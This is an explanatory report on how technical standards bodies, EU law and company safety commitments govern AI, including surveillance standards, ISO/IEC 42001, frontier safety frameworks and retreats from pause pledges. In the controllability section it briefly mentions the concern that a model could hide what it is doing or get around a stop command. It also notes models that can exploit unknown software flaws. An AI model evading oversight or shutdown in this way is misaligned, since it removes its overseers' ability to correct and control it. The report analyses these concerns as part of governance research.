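In December 2019, the Financial Times article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, based on leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing surveillance standards at the ITU. The companies included the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua, and the state-owned operator China Telecom. Their proposals covered facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles.

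Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that the standards were meant to let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, so that a city could, for instance, connect one firm's cameras to another firm's recognition software. This has the usual commercial benefits of a standard, but it can also make mass surveillance cheaper. Axios linked the proposals to China's use of surveillance against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Compatibility gives companies no reason to protect the people being filmed, who do not choose the equipment.

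The commercial advantage for Chinese firms is uncertain. If a standard follows a company's existing design, that company can sell compliant products before its rivals and may collect patent royalties. But a common format lets a city replace Dahua's cameras without replacing the whole system. A dominant supplier might earn more by keeping its equipment incompatible with other suppliers' products.

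### New IP

A more ambitious Chinese proposal concerned the internet's own protocols. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the existing internet, reports that in September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to start designing a new protocol system, which they called New IP. In January 2020, Huawei submitted a further proposal to an ITU group on future networks. According to NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*, it involved "extending and redesigning" the internet protocol to support new services by 2030. ITU's *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020) lists a paper that China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei submitted that February.

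The Internet Society warned that a new protocol system such as New IP would probably create several networks that could not work together. It wanted the ITU to let the future networks group finish its analysis first, then check whether other standards bodies were already working on the same needs. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, also opposed New IP. Other critics feared that the new design would give governments more control over users. Some of these organisations had an interest in keeping internet standards outside the ITU. But the operators would have had to buy and run the new equipment, so their opposition was a bad sign for New IP's commercial prospects.

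Supporters of New IP renamed the project "future vertical communication networks". An ITU list of papers for a December 2020 meeting includes one from Chinese companies on the "fundamental differences" between the renamed project and New IP. The meeting did not accept the related questions as new work, and the two study groups agreed to stop discussing New IP at least until the ITU's standards assembly in March 2022. *Status update ITU discussions*, from RIPE, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, reports that the proposed work plan left out questions on which members had not reached consensus.

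Parts of New IP soon returned under other names. The Internet Society identified them in March 2021 proposals on "polymorphic networking" and "immersive real-time communications", and in discussions of 6G mobile networks that June. The ITU's refusal could not stop Huawei from developing the technology or selling it, but it denied the company an official standard to cite when selling abroad.

### Whether ITU approval changes what people buy

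An official standard should matter most to buyers who cannot easily assess the technology themselves. The Financial Times reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. SecureIDNews' *Chinese facial recognition technology makes play for global acceptance* quotes the newspaper as also saying that China had agreed to supply infrastructure and surveillance technology to such countries under its Belt and Road programme. A ministry with few engineers might copy an ITU standard into its requirements for suppliers, as many poorer countries use Codex texts in their food laws. A company whose products already met the standard would then have an advantage.

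This is plausible, but the reports include no purchasing figures. A government that receives a Chinese loan for a surveillance system may buy Chinese equipment whether or not the ITU has approved a standard for it. To separate the effect of the loan from that of the standard, a researcher could compare contracts before and after the ITU approved a standard, including in countries without Chinese finance. If suppliers' products and market shares changed only where governments had copied the standard's text, that would be good evidence that approval affected purchases.

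The ITU, ISO and IEC approved both H.264 and VVC, a much newer video format that compresses better, so their approval cannot explain why H.264 spread faster. They finished VVC in 2020, yet only 4% of respondents in the 2026 industry survey used it in production, although 29% planned to adopt it. Streaming Media Blog attributes the slow adoption to licensing problems and immature software tools. VVC may still catch up, but H.264 was already in iPhones and Blu-ray players six years after its approval. More respondents, 40%, planned to deploy AV1 in 2026, although it has no ITU approval. AV1 came from an alliance of technology companies that wanted a royalty-free format, though patent pools now claim royalties on it too.

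ITU approval on its own seems to help most when companies want a common format, have not yet settled on one, and can use the official choice at an acceptable price. It did not help rival protocols overcome TCP/IP's lead, even when government purchasing rules favored them. It also gives firms little reason to take on a burden for other people's benefit. For example, the latest edition of H.264 lets a video carry a request to restrict its use by AI. Phone makers have to follow H.264's decoding rules for their customers to see the picture, but an AI company can ignore the request and the video will still play.

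## ISO and ITU standards for artificial intelligence

The ITU, ISO and the IEC developed H.264 together, but most formal AI standards come from SC 42, a committee that belongs only to ISO and the IEC. They set it up in 2017, and the American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published standards and 31 participating countries. By spring 2026 the committee had 45 published standards, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that more than 250 experts were expected at the committee's April 2026 meeting.

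### What SC 42 has published

SC 42 began with vocabulary and general advice. One standard defines common terms, another adapts ISO's guidance on risk management to AI, and several cover the quality of data. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) observes that standards bodies had concentrated on AI in general and done little specifically on the safety of frontier models.

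A 2024 specification on controllability comes closest, among the published documents, to addressing loss of control of an AI system. It appears in the British committee's list, BSI's *ART/1*, and describes how designers can let a person observe the state of an automated system and take over from it. In a warehouse, for example, an operator needs to see what a robot is doing and have enough time to stop it. The specification helps when a machine obeys the stop command. Researchers who worry about loss of control are mainly concerned with a model that hides what it is doing or finds a way around the command, and the specification has no test for that.

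SC 42 is also writing a series on testing. An overview came out in November 2025. A part on verification and validation, which covers methods such as simulation and mathematical proof, reached its final draft in 2026. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ISO registered the project in April 2025 and describes the text as "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks, choosing methods of attack and planning the exercise. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, covers systems that answer written prompts with text. ISO says this part will address "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)" and how to interpret and document results.

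Parts 7 and 8 are the most relevant to frontier models, but their scopes don't mention a list of dangerous capabilities to test for or a result that should stop a release. A company could follow the red-teaming guidance to test whether its chatbot insults customers without testing whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. The drafts could still make frontier tests easier to compare if they lead testers to record how long they tested the model and what tools they gave it.

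### The ITU and labels for AI-generated media

The ITU has worked on AI mainly through an annual summit and through focus groups, which study a subject before formal drafting starts. Fort cites criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including large American companies, left as a result. Fort therefore considers ISO and the IEC more promising. The ITU is unlikely to influence American frontier AI developers that do not take part.

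The ITU has been more active on ways to tell where a picture or video came from. It works with ISO and the IEC in a joint group on AI and multimedia authenticity, which has mapped the existing standards and looked for gaps. One of the main methods is "content credentials", developed by an industry coalition called C2PA. A camera or image generator attaches a record of how the picture was made, computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both. The signature uses X.509 certificates, the same format secure websites use. If someone later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches.

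Newspapers have a reason to adopt credentials because they help prove that photographs are genuine. But a fraudster can remove the credentials by taking a screenshot, and viewers cannot conclude that a picture without them is fake. These labels address deception by people who use AI and do not affect what a model can do.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the SC 42 standard that auditors use to certify companies. It covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. So a bank that buys a chatbot can seek the same certificate as the company that trained the underlying model.

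ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 but adds requirements specific to AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and separately assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, covering training data, testing, suppliers, ways for staff to report concerns, and other subjects. The organisation must state which controls it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

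For a recently released model, an auditor might ask for the impact assessment, the test plan and results, and the name of the manager who approved the release. The auditor does not normally test the model. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of the bodies that carry out these audits.

The standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers each find that their new model gives real help with cyberattacks. The first holds its model back because its policy forbids releasing such a model. The second sells its model because its policy allows release if a senior manager accepts the risk in writing, and a manager has signed. Both have followed their procedures and can keep their certificates, though the second developer's auditor would have objected if it had never considered the risk.

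Several large AI companies obtained certificates within about a year and a half of the standard's publication. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for a few named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant the same year. Each certificate applies only within its stated scope, so one for an office assistant need not cover the training of the model behind it or the use of unreleased models inside the company, where some of the most serious risks could arise.

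There is little sign that certification changed what these companies do. Anthropic published its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, three months before the standard came out, so the standard cannot have caused that policy. Preparing for an audit may have led the company to keep better records. Nobody appears to have compared certified AI developers with uncertified ones, or the same developer before and after certification. Potoski and Prakash used monthly compliance data to study ISO 14001, but no regulator keeps similar records on AI models.

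### How European law gives standards force

In the European Union, a voluntary standard can give a company a legal advantage. The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on developers of general-purpose models. Many of these duties are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust, but the law does not specify how to measure either. EU product law has left such details to standards since 1985.

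The procedure starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks recognised standards bodies to write a standard. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the text, and the Commission checks whether it covers what the law requires. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it is taken to comply with the law unless shown otherwise.

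A maker of recruitment software may ignore a harmonised standard on accuracy, but it must then persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough. Makers of some biometric systems have a stronger reason to follow harmonised standards, because they can assess their own products only if they apply the standards fully, and must otherwise bring in an outside assessor. Both kinds of company therefore have a reason to follow the standards even if no customer asks them to.

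#### The missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that governments gave final approval in June 2026 to an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

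| AI systems covered | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law did not formally depend on the standards, since companies could have complied without them. But lawmakers were reluctant to enforce broad duties before companies knew how to meet them, so when the private committees fell behind on the standards, lawmakers delayed the law too. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only postponed the law's excessive demands and did not reduce them.

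The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, was published in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems, so it too concerns procedures more than the behaviour of a particular model. The other standards are still in development. The draft cybersecurity standard went to national members for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) records. CEN and CENELEC are also considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would also have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

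Standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, are further behind. The AI Act would also give developers who followed such standards a presumption of conformity, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead refers developers to a code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

### Standards in Chinese and American rules

China has both compulsory and recommended national standards, and a compulsory one on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must also register them with the internet regulator. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out how to test models for registration. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is not supposed to answer. The document was formally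 guidance, but the regulator can withhold registration, so developers have the same kind of reason to comply as drug companies have to follow ICH guidelines. Many of the questions concern political content that the state forbids, so a model that passes is not necessarily safe in other respects.

China also wants to shape international standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (People's Daily, 2026) cites the country's market regulator for the total, made up of 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries. The industry projects include smart cities, factory maintenance and water supply, and the announcement shows little sign of work on frontier risks. Leading a project does not guarantee that other members will approve the result.

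*我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) quotes an official at a Chinese standards institute as saying that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led data quality standard as an important reference for assessing compliance. European experts may well consult it, but in October 2026 following it gave a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard for the Act was the one on quality management.

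The United States has no general federal law that makes AI standards compulsory. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and some states have since given voluntary frameworks and standards legal weight. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a possible defence if they follow NIST's framework or another recognised one. California went further that year by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards into it.

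California's law is the most direct link between formal standards and frontier AI, but it lets each developer decide which standards to use. SC 42 has also published little on catastrophic risks that developers could incorporate. A developer can cite ISO/IEC 42001 for its management system but must still define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Objections to the committees

#### Speed

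SC 42's timetable supports the complaint that standards take too long. In April 2024, the committee was working to a 36-month schedule for an amendment to its vocabulary standard, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Work had therefore begun about a year after the release of ChatGPT and was due to finish almost four years after it. In Europe, 41 months passed between the Commission's first request and the first harmonised standard. Fort adds that ISO usually revises standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner.

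Defenders can fairly reply that the general rules in management standards, such as requirements to record test conditions or investigate incidents, will still make sense when models have changed. This defence does not extend to specific tests, which developers may have to replace several times while a committee is drafting.

Committees can also go faster. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, reports that the board overseeing JTC 21 took two decisions in autumn 2025 to help it deliver its standards. Under these exceptional measures, a draft that passes its first vote by national members can skip the second. This gives anyone who spots a problem late less chance to fix it, and small organisations with few staff are the most likely to be late.

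#### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the JTC 21 committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The count does not show whose arguments prevailed, but companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, which most charities cannot afford to do.

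Outsiders cannot easily check what happens there because the committee does not publish its agendas, minutes or list of participants. When the campaigners asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, it said it had no documents showing them. They then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) calls these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

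The Commission says in its defence that it supervises the work closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have involved small firms and social groups. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, which is a serious check. But its officials have no vote, and it says it may not interfere with the technical content. Regulators have more control in ICH, where they alone approve the final guideline.

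SC 42 is somewhat more open about who takes part. ISO lists Consumers International, the trade union confederation and several UN agencies among the committee's official partners. These partners can see and comment on drafts, but only national bodies vote.

#### Immature science

A standard can limit only what people can measure. ICH could set a limit in E14 because researchers could measure the QT interval and check each study with a drug of known effect. Researchers have no equally reliable way to measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities. A standard might, for example, bar the release of any model that solves more than 30% of a set of hacking problems. A model might solve 20% with a simple prompt and 45% after a week of work on better instructions and tools, so it would pass or fail depending on how hard the testers tried. Its developer would have little reason to pay for the extra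 week.

In a 2024 plan that Fort summarises, NIST judged that shared testing practices, information about the origin of digital content, and incident response plans were ready for standards, but that methods for interpreting how a model reaches its answers needed more basic research. This distinction is sensible, and it weakens the argument for waiting until the science is complete. A committee could already specify what testers must report, who may test, and when a developer must disclose an incident, and set the limits later.

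#### Too few safety specialists

Critics also say that people who study catastrophic risks from AI are rare in the committees. This is plausible, because drafting is slow and mostly unpaid, and few employers other than large companies support it. But Corporate Europe Observatory's categories do not separate safety specialists from other experts, and without a public list of members nobody can count them. Some safety specialists take part in Europe, including staff of the French non-profit SaferAI. Even a few can influence a working group significantly if they are willing to write the first draft.

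### What AI safety institutes have contributed

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Fort argues that they are well placed to help write standards because they combine technical staff with public authority, and some have tested frontier models. In August 2024, however, Fort described their involvement in standards as fairly limited.

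Fort compares three groups in which the institutes could work. The first is the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, including the United States, the EU and Japan. Fort expects this group to be quick and expert but to lack legitimacy elsewhere, and thinks it would suit work on safety thresholds. A group built around the United States and China might agree on incident response. A global group like SC 42 would have the most legitimacy but be slower and less expert. These ratings are Fort's judgements, but they point to a difficulty, because the group best able to set a threshold would leave out China and could not bind Chinese developers.

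The institutes have done their most useful work so far outside the committees. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. Other testers can use it to repeat an evaluation, so it serves in practice as a compatibility standard. Several institutes have also tested the same models together and found that apparently minor choices about how to run a test can change the results, which a committee needs to know before it can write a reliable method.

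The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, came closest to a standard on dangerous capabilities. Its draft guidance on misuse, first issued in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, advises developers to predict whether a planned model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, measure that risk before release and protect the model from theft. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers choose how much risk to accept. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from its name and giving standards a more prominent place in its work.

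## International voluntary commitments by AI companies

Since 2023, governments have also asked AI companies for public commitments, something NIST did not do in its draft guidance on misuse. Earlier soft law on AI was mostly more general. *Soft law 2.0*, a review of 634 voluntary AI programmes published by the end of 2019, classed 79% of them as principles, recommendations or strategies. Most of the newer commitments name the companies that made them, so outsiders can compare each company's promises with its actions.

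### The main instruments

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima process. The code contains 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and public reporting (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Companies do not sign it, unlike some national commitments, but since February 2025 they have been able to report how they apply it by answering a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them, so a company with weak practices can take part if it is willing to describe those practices.

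At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but no one was assigned to check their compliance. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the first signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will find and control severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that companies also had to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, describe how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not.

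The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it supports binding duties under the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that developers of the riskiest models can sign the code to demonstrate compliance, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and developers that refuse to sign must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission is due to start enforcing the Act against these developers in August 2026, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

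The newest commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and leaves the list open. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

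Developers that joined the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to share warnings of serious incidents. But developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company can comply without changing them. Signatories must also follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but few such standards exist for catastrophic risks. The Dutch version adds verification to the list of urgent priorities but doesn't name anyone to carry it out.

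The Paris Call also sets no common limit on risk. Two and a half years earlier, at Seoul, 27 countries had agreed to work on one, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Researchers have had the most time to check compliance with the eight commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy without the developer's safeguards.

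Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored anything and none scored above 67%.)

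A company could score zero without breaking its commitments, because the signatories had promised public reports on only some of these subjects. A company may also have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Without the four labelling indicators, the average score falls below 50%.

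It is harder still to tell whether the commitments changed what companies do. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

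### From the Seoul promise to company thresholds

The Seoul commitments are better evidence of influence, because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, which most of them did not yet have. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a published framework that September. By the end of 2025 there were twelve. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, which was probably not a coincidence.

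Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that missed the deadline and had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed, but are in neither this group nor the twelve with frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

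#### What the thresholds say

A full risk threshold would state both the severity of an outcome and the highest acceptable probability of it. For example, a company might refuse to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. If tests show that a model can perform a specified dangerous task, the company is supposed to have specified safeguards in place before it continues developing the model or releases it.

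Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They found that no company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both definitions cover only severity, so neither company would clearly break its policy by releasing a model with a 5% chance of causing such harm.

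Numerical capability thresholds were also rare. OpenAI had one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check this. Most other companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. None set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

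Most companies weakened the promise to stop in their frameworks. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest capability level until it had adequate safeguards. Meta also promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes a model no more dangerous than a rival's. In xAI's framework, the company "may" shut a system down. Eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on this commitment.

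Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. Scores were low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps were technically avoidable. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It disclosed this, but G42's ranking still warrants some caution.

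These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may be more careful in private than its policy suggests, or may ignore the policy. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the document in which developers normally report them.

#### How companies changed their thresholds

The case of xAI is the most troubling. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers certain information. xAI may have decided that the draft thresholds were badly chosen, but it gave no clear justification for removing them.

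Google DeepMind broadened and loosened its framework in 2025. It added coverage of harmful manipulation and of models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But where the earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example for one of its AI research thresholds, the new version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company also stopped naming the internal councils responsible for decisions, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

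Several frameworks contain a version of this last provision. It is reasonable for one company, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if each company bases its standards on what the others do, one careless release can weaken the standards of all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds would penalise careful companies whose competitors carry on regardless.

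### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic had committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version of its policy, published in February 2026, removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company acting alone could not implement some of the security measures it had planned. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish regular reports on risk, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

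The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its pause commitment. The institute's expert reviewers described the retreat from such commitments, by Anthropic and others, as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their objection has force because a promise to stop matters only when a company has a strong reason to continue. Competition was always the most likely reason, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might not pause.

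The old commitment was also weaker than it sounded, because it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 version therefore widened an existing exception. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, with explaining its reasons at length. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but a company can still rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient, much as infant formula makers can with their own marketing policies.

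After dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic still chose to keep its Mythos model from general release in the first half of 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5. Within days the US Commerce Department, which had the legal power to do so, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

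### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including questionnaire answers from five companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

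Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

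| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

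The two percentage columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate public evidence that a company had done something, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave partial credit based on how firmly and precisely it had promised future action. Google's drop from 77% to 20% therefore doesn't show that its conduct worsened sharply within a year. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, which is more informative, although all three reward companies for publishing a lot.

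The index also reflects the institute's priorities. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly why a company received a C rather than a D. The retreat from pause pledges is firmer evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

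### Conduct under the EU code

If a regulator's backing makes a difference, companies should behave better under the EU code than under the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found some support for this in the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

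Other evidence casts doubt on whether signing the code improves companies' safety practices. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their public frameworks in August and September 2025, within weeks of signing the code's safety chapter. Mistral also signed but finished last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and was the only company whose grade improved. However, the signature itself may matter little, because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, and California's law requires large developers to publish frameworks anyway.

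Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have given the regulator a document that the index's reviewers never saw, and xAI may have made firmer promises there than in public. A bigger problem is that the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin, so the index cannot show how companies behave when they face a fine.

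Legal penalties can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each breach of their own frameworks. In December 2025, shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. A lawyer would probably advise any company to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it can be fined for breaking. The company may then promise less in that document, but it has a stronger reason to keep those promises.

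### The network of AI safety institutes

The Paris Call also relies on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make test methods and results easier to compare. Governments launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later removed "safety" from the name, as the United States did with its own institute. The network's members include the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes.

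The network's joint tests do not appear to have changed what developers do. The early exercises used models that anyone could already download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the results came too late to affect their release. The institutes were mainly comparing their own methods, which puts little pressure on developers.

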